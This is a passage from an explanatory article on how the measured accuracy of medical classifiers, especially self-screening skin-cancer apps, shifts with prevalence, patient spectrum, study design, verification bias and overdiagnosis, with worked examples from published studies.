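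Most diseases in this field have no natural cutoff. Blood pressure, blood sugar and the disorder of cells in a mole all vary by degrees, and doctors choose the point at which to diagnose disease. A test error is most likely to change the diagnosis when the true value is close to that cutoff. If the cutoff is 130 mm Hg, a reading that is 5 mm Hg too low misclassifies a person at 132 but not a person at 160. A test therefore makes more mistakes in groups where more people are near the cutoff.

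Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated this effect by giving each imaginary person a true value, defining disease as a value above a cutoff, and using an imperfect test to estimate the value. They then shifted the whole population toward lower values, as happens when a test moves from a hospital to the general public. Fewer people had the disease, and those who did had values closer to the cutoff, so sensitivity fell. Healthy people had values further from the cutoff, so specificity rose. Over the simulated range, both measures varied by about 30%, and the likelihood ratios changed tenfold.

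Prevalence alone does not determine sensitivity and specificity. In the first simulation, sensitivity was 85% and specificity 95% in a group with 20% prevalence. Another simulation used a population with two separate clusters, one clearly ill and one clearly healthy, and few people in between. At the same 20% prevalence, sensitivity was 98% and specificity 99%. Researchers create this second kind of population when they recruit patients from a hospital and healthy volunteers from somewhere else.

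Specificity also depends on which people without the disease are tested, because few markers are unique to one disease. Doctors use a protein called B-type natriuretic peptide to help diagnose heart failure, but kidney failure and high pressure in the arteries of the lungs can also raise it. The test will give many false alarms in a ward full of such patients but should give few among healthy 40-year-olds. Similarly, the benign moles that reach a specialist disproportionately resemble cancer, so an app that correctly calls 78% of them benign could do so for a larger share of ordinary moles at home.

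A classifier's specificity could also fall when people use it at home. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) note in *Causality matters in medical imaging* that nothing guarantees a model's performance on kinds of variation missing from its training data. A specialist's archive probably contains few bruises, insect bites or ink stains, and people at home may photograph all of these. Early disease among the public tends to lower sensitivity, while the scarcity of look-alikes tends to raise specificity. Unfamiliar harmless marks lower specificity again, by an amount that nobody can work out from clinic data.

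A test's measured accuracy can differ greatly between groups of patients. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021) cites a meta-analysis of MRI scans for ruptured silicone breast implants, in which accuracy was 14 times higher (presumably as a ratio of odds) in studies of women with symptoms than in studies of women without them. Many self-screeners have no symptoms. In an example from Usher-Smith and colleagues, an exercise test for coronary artery disease had a positive likelihood ratio of 17.0 in patients with a systolic pressure (the higher number in a reading) of 100 to 140, but only 3.8 in patients above that range.

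Individual cases prove little about tests in general, so in 2013 Leeflang and colleagues examined 23 meta-analyses, each of which pooled studies of one test. Usher-Smith and colleagues report that prevalence had a statistically significant association with sensitivity or specificity in about one in three. Specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each percentage point rise in prevalence, while sensitivity followed no consistent pattern. The largest changes within a single meta-analysis reached 40 percentage points.

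Murad, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*, repeated the analysis with 6,909 studies from 552 meta-analyses. With that much data, sensitivity also varied with prevalence. They compared studies of the same test, divided into quarters by prevalence. In the highest-prevalence quarter, the odds that a test would correctly identify an ill person were 1.47 times those in the lowest quarter, and the odds that it would correctly identify a healthy person were 0.47 times those in the lowest. A test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity in the lowest quarter would thus have about 85% sensitivity and 81% specificity in the highest.

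Applying these ratios in reverse gives a rough idea of what might happen to the skin app. If its published studies belong in the top quarter and home use in the bottom one, a sensitivity of 80% would become 73%, and a specificity of 78% would become 88%. Among 10,000 users with 20 cases, false alarms would fall from 2,196 to about 1,170, and the app would miss five cases instead of four. This is a better outcome than if sensitivity and specificity stayed constant, but there would still be more than 70 false alarms for each case found.

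This estimate is weaker than the arithmetic suggests, because the ratios are averages over hundreds of unrelated tests, and conditions in a hospital or clinic are very different from those at home, where the lighting may be bad. Murad and colleagues think prevalence is a proxy for the severity of disease, and do not claim that it causes the change. They also list other possible causes, including errors in the reference standard and differences in threshold between studies. They advise doctors to compare the prevalence in a study with that among their own patients, and to treat a large gap as a warning about the study's sensitivity and specificity. Only 14 of the 92 systematic reviews in their sample discussed the spectrum effect.

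### Correcting a classifier for prevalence

The one-line correction that turned 55% into 3.5% for the skin app works under what machine learning researchers call *label shift*, where the share of each class changes between the old setting and the new one but the cases within each class look the same as before. In symbols, P(*Y*) changes and P(*X* | *Y*) does not, where *Y* is the diagnosis and *X* is the photograph or signal.

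The spectrum effect is a change in P(*X* | *Y*), the distribution of images *X* for a given diagnosis *Y*. Early melanomas look different from late ones, so melanomas seen in a cancer clinic look different on average from those among people who check their own skin. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) calls this conditional shift, and Castro and colleagues call it manifestation shift when the disease itself shows up differently in the body. Castro and colleagues consider a change in prevalence correctable if the new prevalence is known, for example from an epidemiological study. They think manifestation shift can't be corrected without strong assumptions about the form of the difference.

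Usher-Smith and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical test for bacterial infection in general practice patients with coughs and colds, 10% of whom have a bacterial infection. A study of 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic and 60 controls from an orthopedic clinic gives the test 97% sensitivity and 97% specificity. At 10% prevalence, a positive result would then mean a 78% chance of bacterial infection. A study in the general population gives 72% sensitivity and 92% specificity, which puts the chance at 50%, so the first estimate was far too high even though it used the correct prevalence.

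Some methods estimate the new prevalence from the classifier's own output, because a company rarely has diagnoses for its users. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) proposes one and states that it assumes each class looks the same in both settings. If that assumption is false, the estimate is wrong. The simplest version of such a method works backward from the share of users flagged. In the milder of the invented groups above, with a true prevalence of 29%, the watch would alert 14.2% of wearers. A company that assumed its original sensitivity of 41.2% and specificity of 92.3% would conclude that only 19% of them had hypertension. It would then put the chance of hypertension after an alert at 56%, when the true figure was 70%.

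Even simple corrections for prevalence are uncommon. In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) looked at 53 research papers that used the same public medical image collections as they did. Only one mentioned recalibration, which adjusts a model's scores to match real frequencies. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), a paper on software that spots early cancer in the gullet, reports that developers still commonly pay too little attention to changes in prevalence.

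Godau and colleagues trained neural networks on 30 medical image tasks, including X-rays, MRI scans and endoscope images. They drew test sets in which one class was up to ten times as common as another, and adjusted each model using only an estimate of the new prevalence. On two-class tasks, the adjustment cut wrong decisions by about 25% on average.

But Godau and colleagues made each new "setting" by drawing different proportions of each class from the same pool of images. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) notes that label shift always holds when researchers reweight data by class, because the cases within each class stay the same. Such an experiment therefore cannot detect a spectrum effect, however large it would be in practice. Godau and colleagues state that their method does not account for changes in how disease appears, and that checking it on real data from the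 new setting is indispensable.

In *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, van Amsterdam (2024) argues that sensitivity and specificity can stay fixed when the mix of patients changes. He separates diagnosis, where the disease causes the signs that a model reads, from prognosis, where present traits such as age and cholesterol lead to a future disease. A diagnostic model keeps the same sensitivity, specificity and AUC in a new setting if only how common the disease is changes and the disease produces its signs in the same way everywhere. For a prognostic model, the predicted probabilities stay correct instead, and the AUC changes.

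Van Amsterdam tested this on published models for cardiovascular disease, comparing each model's original AUC with its AUC in later studies elsewhere. The AUC of prognostic models varied about eight times as much as that of diagnostic ones. This supports the idea that diagnostic tests perform more consistently across settings, but the evidence is thin, since only 16 of the 1,170 later studies concerned diagnostic models. He also accepts that the spectrum effect violates his condition in practice. Many diagnostic models use traits such as age that help cause the disease, and the "disease" may itself be a label that doctors attach to a collection of effects.

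Both exceptions apply to the watch. Hypertension is defined by a cutoff on a continuous scale, and an optical pulse signal probably reflects the wearer's age as well as their blood pressure. A model that relies partly on age would give young people lower scores whether or not they had hypertension, which would produce the lower sensitivity and higher specificity that Apple found in them. *Transportability of Prognostic Markers* (2025) examines markers used to predict later disease. It works out what would have to stay constant for their sensitivity to carry over from one population to another, and concludes that the conditions are very particular. It finds no simple set of conditions for specificity.

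Given this weighted average, a developer could partly remedy the problem by treating stage 1 and stage 2, or early and late melanoma, as separate classes and correcting for the share of each. Cases within these narrower classes should look more alike from one setting to the next. But the developer would need to know how severe the undiagnosed cases among its users are, which is harder to find out than how many there are.

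### A model that learned the type of exam

When a training set mixes patients who were tested for different reasons, a classifier can also learn to tell those reasons apart. Tsue, Mombourquette and colleagues (2023) showed this with breast X-rays in *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography*. Women in their data had either a routine screening exam or a diagnostic exam, which doctors order to look into a symptom or an earlier finding. In the American part of the data, 0.9% of screening exams and 10.2% of diagnostic exams showed cancer.

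The researchers trained a neural network on screening and diagnostic exams together, partly because the diagnostic exams supplied many more cancers to learn from. On the American test exams, the AUC was 0.861 for screening exams, 0.862 for diagnostic exams and 0.903 for the two combined. The researchers call this higher combined AUC the *AUC paradox*.

This can happen because the AUC measures how often a model gives the higher score to the exam with cancer in a random pair of one exam with cancer and one without. In the combined test set, 327 of the 429 cancers came from diagnostic exams, and 11,491 of the 14,382 cancer-free exams came from screening. About 61% of random pairs therefore matched a diagnostic exam with cancer against a screening exam without it. A model that gives every diagnostic exam a somewhat higher score ranks more of those pairs correctly, even if it is no better at detecting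 signs of cancer. The higher scores don't help it rank exams of the same type.

A separate model trained to predict from the image alone whether an exam was screening or diagnostic reached an AUC of 0.798. The features the cancer model learned also predicted exam type, with an AUC of about 0.73. The cancer model generally gave diagnostic exams higher scores than screening exams, even among women without cancer.

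Part of that may be the spectrum effect, since healthy women who have a diagnostic exam are likely to have lumps or dense areas that resemble cancer. The better evidence for a shortcut came when Tsue and colleagues trained the model on screening exams only. This removed three quarters of the American training cancers (2,617 of 3,467), which would normally make a model worse, but its AUC on American screening exams rose from 0.861 to 0.882. On diagnostic exams, its AUC fell from 0.862 to 0.809. The combined AUC dropped from 0.903 to 0.862, so the paradox disappeared. A buyer who compared only the combined AUCs would have chosen the model that was worse at screening.

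The gain in screening is uncertain, because the American test set had only 102 cancers in screening exams and the margins of error for the two AUCs overlap (0.818 to 0.898 before, 0.844 to 0.912 after). The training and test images also came from the same sites, and the company Whiterabbit AI paid for the work. The inflation of the combined figure is better supported, because it appeared again when the researchers pooled data from two countries. Their original model had an AUC of 0.945 on American and British screening exams together, but 0.838 on the American exams alone and 0.892 on the British exams alone. The British collection had a much higher share of cancers (31.4% against 0.9%), and the model gave British exams higher scores.

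A classifier can score well partly by recognizing which images come from diagnostic exams, because those exams are done when somebody already suspects a problem. Part of its measured accuracy then comes from a doctor's judgment. A person who photographs a mole at home has no referral, so the classifier loses that part of its accuracy in self-screening.

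## How studies choose and check their cases

The mammography model looked better than it was because its test set mixed two kinds of exam. Researchers can unknowingly inflate a classifier's measured accuracy in a similar way through routine decisions about whom to recruit, which images to keep, who takes the pictures and which patients get a biopsy.

SkinVision's sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 78% come from a review that recorded how each study chose and checked its cases. For *Algorithm based smartphone apps to assess risk of skin cancer in adults*, Freeman, Dinnes and colleagues (2020) looked for every test, up to April 2019, of an app that rates skin photographs automatically. They found nine studies, with between 15 and 199 lesions each. The review's verdicts on particular apps are now out of date. Two of the six named apps had already left the market after the US Federal Trade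 Commission fined their marketers for deceptive claims, and SkinVision has released new versions since. The faults the reviewers listed in the studies are still common.

SkinVision's 80% sensitivity and 78% specificity come from a single Dutch study, which tested the app on 108 lesions from dermatology patients, 35 of them malignant or premalignant. The review's summary gives these figures beside a total of 267 lesions, but that total combines three studies, one of which tested an earlier app, SkinScan, on 15 lesions. In the Dutch study, the original app rated only 26% of the 35 malignant or premalignant lesions as high risk, with a specificity of 75%. A revised version rated 71% of them as high risk, with a specificity of 56%. The app reached 80% and 78% only when patients also answered questions about the lesion, such as its texture and symptoms.

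### Cases and controls from different places

A test set of confirmed cancers and harmless lesions from a separate source tends to have the two clusters that raised accuracy in Usher-Smith and colleagues' simulations. In one of the nine studies, the researchers took 188 images from an archive and excluded lesions that were difficult to diagnose or had an unclear pathology report.

*Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Applications on a Diverse Skin Image Set* (Shah and Agarwal, 2026) tested ChatGPT and three phone apps on 102 images from a Stanford collection, 51 malignant and 51 benign. The collection covers a range of skin tones, unlike many older ones. But the researchers chose the proportion of cancers, and the benign images may not resemble what people photograph at home.

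A study of COVID-19 shows how much a classifier's apparent accuracy can depend on recruitment. During the pandemic, many groups built software meant to detect infection from the sound of a cough or voice, which anyone with a phone could have used. *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening* (Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) counted 93 papers that reported promising results, 44 of them with an AUC or similar measure above 0.90.

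In one study, part of the UK government's response to the COVID-19 pandemic, 67,842 volunteers recorded themselves reading a sentence, breathing out sharply and coughing. All of them had a laboratory test, and 23,514 tested positive. When the researchers trained a model on recordings from some of the volunteers and tested it on recordings from others chosen at random, its AUC was 0.846.

Some volunteers came from the national testing program, where most people had sought a test because they felt ill. Others came from a survey that invited a random sample of the population, which supplied a higher proportion of uninfected people. As a result, the correlation between symptoms and infection was 0.66 among the volunteers, compared with about 0.15 in a random sample of a population with 2% infected. A model could therefore score well by recognizing people who sounded unwell, whatever the cause.

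To remove this effect, Coppock and colleagues built a test set that paired each of 907 infected people with an uninfected person who had the same symptoms, gender, age band and recruitment route. On this matched set the AUC fell to 0.619, with an uncertainty range of 0.594 to 0.644. Infection may not explain all of the remaining performance above chance, because the two groups could still have differed in unrecorded ways, such as background noise.

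Neither figure reflects how accurate the model would be in the general population. The first comes from data that overstate the link between symptoms and infection, and matching removes that link altogether, though part of it is real. So the researchers also built a test set to imitate the general population, with symptoms in 65% of infected people and 20% of the others. There the audio model had an AUC of 0.733. A simple model that used only reported symptoms and personal details such as age had 0.757, and the two combined had 0.787. The questionnaire also did better than the audio model in another group's data (0.79 against 0.68).

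SkinVision's specificity rose from 56% to 78% when patients described their lesions, so the 80% and 78% figures partly reflect the patients' own knowledge. A fair test of what the photograph adds would compare the full app with the questions alone.

### Images that drop out

On a national skin cancer day in the Netherlands, researchers tested SkinVision on 199 lesions that visitors had chosen. The app could not rate 90 (45%), even after up to five attempts per lesion, and the researchers calculated its accuracy from the other 109. In a British study of another app, 14 of 35 images failed. Of the nine studies in Freeman and colleagues' review, only one, a Dutch study of 108 lesions, included every image in its analysis.

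Some researchers also excluded lesions for which the app gave inconsistent results. A German team photographed each of 195 lesions at least three times. They excluded 20 lesions because of poor images, 13 because the app rated pictures of the same lesion both high and low risk, and 18 because the pictures produced a tie between risk levels. On the remaining 144 lesions, 26 of which were melanomas, the app had a sensitivity of 73% (19 of 26) and a specificity of 83% (98 of 118).

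The published figures don't account for how people at home would act on those 51 unclear results. If melanomas were as common among these lesions as among the rest, there would be about nine. If users took an unclear result as reassurance, sensitivity would then fall to 54% (19 of 35). If they took it as a warning, sensitivity would rise to 80% (28 of 35), but specificity would fall to 61% (98 of 160).

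### Who picks the mole and takes the photograph

Clinicians chose the lesions in five of the nine studies, patients chose up to two lesions each in another two, and the remaining two did not report who chose. Who chose seems to make a large difference to the share of lesions that counted as positive, which was 5% and 8% in the studies where patients chose and 18% to 74% where clinicians did. The studies defined a positive differently, which explains part of this gap, but the gap is too wide for that to explain all of it.

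In the two studies where patients chose which lesions to check, SkinVision's results were poor and very uncertain. In one study, it rated as high risk six of the nine lesions that experts thought were malignant or premalignant. In the other, it rated as high risk two of the eight lesions that experts wanted to biopsy. Few of the lesions went to a pathologist, so these studies measured agreement with a dermatologist's opinion.

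Most of the studies also accepted only pigmented lesions, which excludes the 2% to 8% of melanomas that have little or no pigment. A user has no reason to know that most of these studies left out pink spots.

None of the nine studies had people photograph their own skin with their own phones. Researchers took the pictures in seven, and the other two used archives. The developers of CaptureTumor, a Chinese app that looks for tumors on and around the eye, trained their model on photographs from slit lamps, the microscopes that eye doctors use, and also tested it on smartphone images. According to AJMC's *Smartphone-Enabled Imaging Part of Strategy in Screening Rare Ocular Malignancies* (2026), the AUC for telling malignant from benign was 0.945 on slit-lamp images from other patients, but 0.787 on smartphone images.

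The developers attributed the drop in accuracy to blur, bad exposure and lesions that filled too little of the frame. After they added on-screen guidance and improved the image processing, the AUC on smartphone images was 0.905. The comparison is rough because each figure comes from a different set of patients, but it suggests that poor photographs greatly reduce accuracy and that an app can recover much of the loss by helping people take better ones.

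### When doctors check mostly the flagged lesions

Researchers usually have a pathologist's diagnosis for the suspicious lesions but for few of the others, because diagnosing every lesion this way would mean cutting out thousands of moles that look harmless. *Verification bias* is the error in measured accuracy that arises when the test result influences who gets the reference standard, here the pathologist's diagnosis.

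Suppose an app with a true sensitivity of 80% and a true specificity of 78% rates 10,000 lesions, 50 of them cancers. Doctors then remove and examine every lesion the app flags and a random 5% of the rest.

| | All cancers | All harmless lesions | Checked cancers | Checked harmless lesions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| App flags the lesion | 40 | 2,189 | 40 | 2,189 |
| App does not flag it | 10 | 7,761 | 0.5 | 388 |
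| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 40.5 | 2,577 |

Among the checked lesions, the app caught 40 of 40.5 cancers, an apparent sensitivity of about 99%. It cleared only 388 of 2,577 harmless lesions, an apparent specificity of about 15%. The sensitivity is far too high and the specificity far too low, because nearly all the lesions that the app cleared, rightly or wrongly, went unchecked.

The correction is to scale the checked lesions back up. If doctors checked a share *f* of the unflagged lesions and found *c* cancers and *d* harmless lesions among them, the full unflagged group should contain about *c* / *f* cancers and *d* / *f* harmless lesions. With *a* cancers and *b* harmless lesions among the flagged,

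corrected sensitivity = *a* / (*a* + *c* / *f*)

corrected specificity = (*d* / *f*) / (*b* + *d* / *f*)

Here *f* is 0.05, so dividing by *f* turns the half cancer into 10 and the 388 harmless lesions (388.05 before rounding) into 7,761. This gives the true sensitivity, 40 / 50 or 80%, and the true specificity, 7,761 / 9,950 or 78%.

In practice the corrected sensitivity is very unstable. If the classifier misses ten cancers and each has a 5% chance of being checked, about 60% of such studies would find none of them, and the correction would leave sensitivity at 100%. About 32% would find exactly one, which the correction would count as 20, giving a sensitivity of 67%. The corrected specificity varies little because it is based on several hundred lesions.

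The formula also assumes that doctors picked the 5% at random. If they picked the unflagged lesions that worried them most, they might find five of the ten missed cancers. Multiplying five by 20 gives an estimate of 100 missed cancers, which is twice the actual total of all cancers, and a "corrected" sensitivity of 29%. Studies can fix this by checking many more of the unflagged lesions or by following them long enough for missed cancers to become apparent. Freeman and colleagues recommend a pathologist's examination for some lesions and follow-up for the rest.

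Researchers often take a third approach and count the unchecked lesions as harmless. In the example, doctors would then record no missed cancers, so sensitivity would be 100%. Specificity would be 7,771 of 9,960, or 78%, which matches the true value to the nearest percent. This error is harder to spot than the previous one because nothing in the results looks odd.

A newer SkinVision study, published after Freeman and colleagues finished their search, had several of these faults. It reported a sensitivity of 95.1% and a specificity of 78.3%. Of its 285 malignant or premalignant lesions, 195 came from earlier clinic studies with images taken by experts. The other 90 were melanomas in people who used the app themselves, but the study included them only because the app had rated them medium or high risk, a dermatologist had agreed, and the user had uploaded the pathology report. This excluded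 any app user's melanoma that the app had rated low risk. If the app caught 80% of its users' melanomas, it would have missed about 22 for every 90 it caught. For the roughly 6,000 benign lesions, the reference standard was one dermatologist's opinion of one online photograph.

### One app, two reference standards

At the University Hospital of Basel in 2021, dermatologists examined 1,204 pigmented lesions on 114 patients at high risk of melanoma, about half of whom had already had the disease. Staff then photographed the same lesions with the smartphone app SkinVision. Jahn, Navarini and colleagues (2022) report in *Over-Detection of Melanoma-Suspect Lesions by a CE-Certified Smartphone App* that the app flagged 224 lesions and the dermatologists flagged nine. Two hospital imaging systems that apply their own AI to magnified images flagged 47 and 39.

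Pathologists examined only 61 of the lesions and found six melanomas. The app flagged 224 lesions as suspicious and the dermatologists flagged nine, and both sets included five of the six melanomas.

Jahn and colleagues calculated the app's accuracy in two ways.

| Reference standard | Lesions | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathologist's examination | 61 | 83% | 60% |
| Dermatologist and both imaging systems | 1,204 | 41% | 83% |

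Specificity is low in the pathology figures because the surgeons mostly removed lesions that a dermatologist or an imaging system had found suspicious, and harmless lesions that look suspicious are the hardest to classify correctly. In the bottom row, a "positive" is any lesion that a dermatologist or either machine suspected. The published counts imply 75 of these, of which the app flagged 31, or 41%. Most of the 75 were probably harmless, so the 41% measures how often the app agreed with those suspicions, not the share of melanomas it catches.

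A more useful estimate comes from treating every lesion except the six known melanomas as harmless. Sensitivity is then five of six, and specificity is 979 of 1,198, or 82%, which is close to the Dutch study's figures. But with only six melanomas, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 36% to nearly 100%.

The app flagged 193 lesions that neither the dermatologists nor the two machines suspected, and this estimate still counts them as harmless. Hardly any of them can have gone to a pathologist. If one was a melanoma, the study counts the dermatologists' answer as correct and the app's as a false alarm, so verification can also make a classifier look less accurate than it is.

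"Over-detection" in the paper's title refers to false positives, since the extra lesions were, as far as anyone knows, harmless. The paper warns that relying on the app could mean removing 259 lesions for each melanoma found. That number is a typical dermatologist's ratio of 9.6 removals per melanoma multiplied by 27, the paper's figure for how much more often the app flags lesions. The paper's own data give a lower number, 224 flags for five melanomas, or about 45 for each, which is still a great many among patients whose risk of melanoma is far above average.

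### Reviews since 2020

Sollis, Bunnell and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 earlier reviews of AI for skin cancer in *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?*, the newest overview of the field. They report that self-screening apps had a sensitivity from 0% to 98% and a specificity from 19% to 100%. These extremes come partly from tiny samples, such as the five melanomas that SkinScan missed. Sollis and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not support use without supervision. But only two of the 37 reviews dealt with self-screening, one from 2018 and the other by Freeman and colleagues, so the overview adds less than its date suggests.

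Sollis and colleagues describe the pictures in these studies as taken by consumers, but this conflicts with what Freeman and colleagues found. *Imaging in Cutaneous Melanoma*, a 2026 review of how doctors image melanoma, also relies on Freeman and colleagues when it advises against using apps on their own. Several recent conclusions about these apps therefore rest largely on the same nine studies.

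The results of newer primary studies look better. Nirula, Gupta and Aldridge (2026), in *How good are artificial intelligence tools at identifying benign skin lesions?*, pooled nine studies with 43,422 lesions, 39% of them malignant, and found a sensitivity of 89% and a specificity of 82%. Three of the studies tested smartphone systems, all under supervision in a clinic, and none tested unsupervised use by the public. Kränke and colleagues' 2023 test of two smartphone algorithms, *New AI-algorithms on smartphones to detect skin cancer in a clinical setting*, also took place at a specialist referral clinic.

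The pooled figures also have the verification problem, because in all nine studies doctors biopsied the suspicious lesions and judged the others by eye. Nirula and colleagues nonetheless rated the risk of bias as low in most of the studies, including the SkinVision study with the 90 melanomas that the app had helped to select. They hope that AI could eventually discharge patients with harmless lesions on its own, but at a sensitivity of 89% it would also discharge 11 of every 100 patients with cancer.

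One entry in their list, a Dutch study of SkinVision, again shows how much the reference standard matters. They list its sensitivity as 87% and its specificity as 70%. Jahn and colleagues cite what appears to be the same study, but with pathology results as the reference standard, and give a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 33%.

### A trial with people at home

Of these studies, the one on the Chinese eye tumor app comes closest to self-screening. Publicity for the app on television, on social media and through community outreach reached 256,053 people. The Ophthalmologist's *Smartphones Spot Ocular Malignancies* (2026) reports that 13,243 of them opened the app and 614 finished the screening, photographing a dark spot on or near the eye. Pathologists confirmed cancer in 20 of the 614, and 19 of the 20 had not known they had it. Fourteen had basal cell carcinoma, a slow-growing skin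 cancer, and six had melanoma.

Those 19 diagnoses are real regardless of how one interprets the accuracy figures, but they are weak evidence of how common such tumors are. Only about one in 400 of the people reached took part, and 3.3% of those who did had a rare cancer, so most participants presumably already had a spot that worried them.

The trial team analyzed 535 of the 614 participants, after excluding those whose images were too poor. The registration of the trial, *artificial intelligence assisted screening of malignant pigmented tumors on the ocular surface*, also excluded tumors without dark pigment. Among the participants analyzed, the app had an AUC of 0.977, a sensitivity of 89.3% and a specificity of 95.9%. The AUC was 0.905 in the earlier test with smartphone images, and the increase is odd because the app had moved from trained operators to people at home.

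Cappellani, Zeppieri and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Ocular Surface Oncology*, trace the problem to the reference standard. Pathology results were available mainly for people who had surgery. For others, the trial relied on a doctor's diagnosis or a remote assessment. The app referred people it rated as high risk, so its ratings strongly influenced who reached a surgeon. The trial did not systematically look for cancer among the people the app had cleared. A specialist assessing a photograph may also miss what it does not show, and would then agree with the app for the wrong reason.

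Cappellani and colleagues add that the trial's main report does not make clear how many cancers the 89.3% is based on. It can't be the 20 confirmed cancers, since catching 17 of them would give 85% and catching 18 would give 90%. The smallest group that gives 89.3% is 28, with 25 caught, so at least eight of the "cancers" would have lacked a pathologist's confirmation.

Ophthalmology Times' *Self-Screening for Ocular Surface Malignancies Using a Smartphone* (2026) also gives the wrong margin of error, 86.7% to 91.9%. The usual formula produces exactly that range if all 535 participants had cancer. For 25 of 28 cancers detected, the range would be about 72% to 98%.

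Undetected cancers would lower the sensitivity estimate further. On the same assumption, the app cleared nearly 500 people. If five of them had a cancer that nobody found, sensitivity would be 25 of 33, or 76%. Checking on those people a year or two later would show whether the app had missed any cancers, but the trial did not assess long-term outcomes.

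## What overdiagnosis is and how it is measured

An accuracy study counts every confirmed cancer that an app detects as a success, even if the patient would have been better off not knowing about it. Even a study that also found every cancer the app missed would not show how many of the detected cancers would ever have caused harm.

### A correct diagnosis with no benefit

Overdiagnosis is the correct diagnosis of a disease that would never have caused symptoms or death in the person's lifetime. In cancer, this happens when a tumor stops growing, for example because it outgrows its blood supply or the immune system contains it, or when it grows so slowly that the person dies of something else first. Overdiagnosis therefore depends on the patient as well as the tumor. The same slow-growing cancer could be overdiagnosed in a woman of 85 but worth finding in a woman of 50.

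A biopsy can expose a false positive. It cannot expose overdiagnosis, because the pathologist looks at the tissue and correctly reports cancer.

Overtreatment is treatment that the patient does not need. It often follows overdiagnosis, but a surgeon can also overtreat a dangerous cancer by removing more tissue than necessary. A doctor who monitors a harmless cancer instead of treating it avoids most of the overtreatment, though the patient still has to live with the diagnosis.

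An incidental finding is something a doctor notices while looking for something else. The term describes how the finding was discovered, and the finding may turn out to be a false alarm, a harmless cancer or a dangerous one.

A test can also find a dangerous disease early without helping the patient, either because no treatment works or because treatment would have worked just as well later. The Lown Institute's *What exactly do we mean by overdiagnosis?* distinguishes this from overdiagnosis because the patient would have been diagnosed anyway.

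The institute, a US health policy group, also distinguishes two sources of overdiagnosis. In maldetection, a test finds a cancer but cannot show whether it matters. In misclassification, the definition of a disease includes people whose condition is too mild to matter. High blood pressure is open to misclassification because professional societies decide where it begins, as PHG Foundation's *My healthy future* points out. When they lower the cutoff, some people are newly classed as having the disease although their health has not changed. Symptomless heart rhythm disorders raise a similar problem, since some people who have them will never have a stroke.

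### What a perfect classifier would do

Suppose 10,000 people check themselves with an app, and 100 of them have a lesion that meets the pathologist's definition of cancer, but only 20 of those lesions would ever do harm. The table compares the skin app described earlier (80% sensitivity, 78% specificity) with a better app and a perfect one. It assumes that each app detects harmful and harmless cancers equally well, and that every positive result leads to a biopsy.

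| | Skin app | Better app (90% and 95%) | Perfect app |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives | 2,178 | 495 | 0 |
| Harmful cancers found | 16 | 18 | 20 |
| Harmful cancers missed | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Overdiagnoses | 64 | 72 | 80 |
| Positive predictive value | 3.5% | 15% | 100% |

Suppose an app makes no mistakes and flags 100 people with cancer, 80 of whom have cancers that would never have harmed them. Those 80 people are overdiagnosed: they cannot benefit from the diagnosis but can be harmed by it. As apps improve, false positives become less common but overdiagnoses increase, because a more sensitive test also finds more of the harmless cancers.

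The perfect app also saves fewer than 20 lives, because some of the 20 people with harmful cancers would have noticed the lesion themselves in time for a cure, and others will die despite early treatment. If early detection saves five of them, the app produces 16 overdiagnoses for each life saved.

A higher threshold would help only if harmful cancers got higher scores than harmless ones. Training on pathologists' labels doesn't directly teach a classifier to score them that way, because all 100 lesions have the same label.

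The 80% figure is invented. The real share varies greatly between diseases, depending on how much harmless disease there is to find and how hard people look for it.

### The pool of undetected disease

Autopsies show most directly how much harmless disease exists. When pathologists examine the organs of people who died of other causes, they find undiagnosed cancers, especially in the prostate and thyroid. Epidemiologists call this silent disease a reservoir. Its measured size depends on how thinly the pathologist slices the organ and on the age of the people who died, so an autopsy figure for one group may not apply to another.

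Welch, Kramer and Black argue in *Epidemiologic Signatures in Cancer* (2019) that reported cancer rates are most unreliable where the reservoir of undetected cancer is large, because the rates then depend on what they call diagnostic scrutiny. Scrutiny increases with more frequent examinations, tests that detect smaller irregularities, or a lower threshold for calling something cancer. Apps that let people check their moles every month make examinations more frequent.

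Screening also distorts the usual measures of success. *Lead time* is how much earlier a person is diagnosed because of screening. Suppose a man's cancer would cause symptoms when he is 67 and kill him at 70. If a scan finds it at 61 and treatment makes no difference, he still dies at 70, but he lives nine years after his diagnosis instead of three. A group of such men would have a five-year survival rate of 100% with screening and 0% without it.

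Overdiagnosis is what happens when the lead time would have outlasted the patient. In a simple model, a growing cancer causes symptoms at a constant yearly rate *s*, and the patient dies of other causes at a constant yearly rate *m*. The chance that death comes first is

*m* / (*m* + *s*)

Ryser, Lange and colleagues (2022), in *Estimation of Breast Cancer Overdiagnosis in a U.S. Breast Screening Cohort*, estimated that a progressive breast cancer is detectable for an average of 6.6 years before it causes symptoms, which makes *s* about 0.15. For a woman whose risk of dying from something else is 0.5% a year, the formula gives a 3% chance that a newly found cancer would never have caused symptoms. At a risk of 3% a year, the chance is 17%. Their fuller model gives similar figures, 3.1% for cancers found at age 50 and 18.1% at 74.

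*Length bias* is the tendency of screening to catch slow disease more easily than fast disease. If ten people a year develop a fast cancer that is detectable for one year before symptoms, and another ten develop a slow cancer that is detectable for nine, then on any given day ten people have a detectable fast cancer and 90 have a detectable slow one. A single round of screening would therefore find nine slow cancers for every fast one, although the two are equally common among new cases. Patients whose cancers were found by screening would do better than other patients even if early treatment helped nobody.

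Screening is especially likely to find harmless, nonprogressive cancers, because they remain detectable until the person dies. Ryser and colleagues estimated that these tumors make up 4.5% of all breast cancers in the stage before symptoms but 6.1% of those found by screening. Their share was highest at the first mammogram, at 8.4%, because that exam finds cases that have built up over many years.

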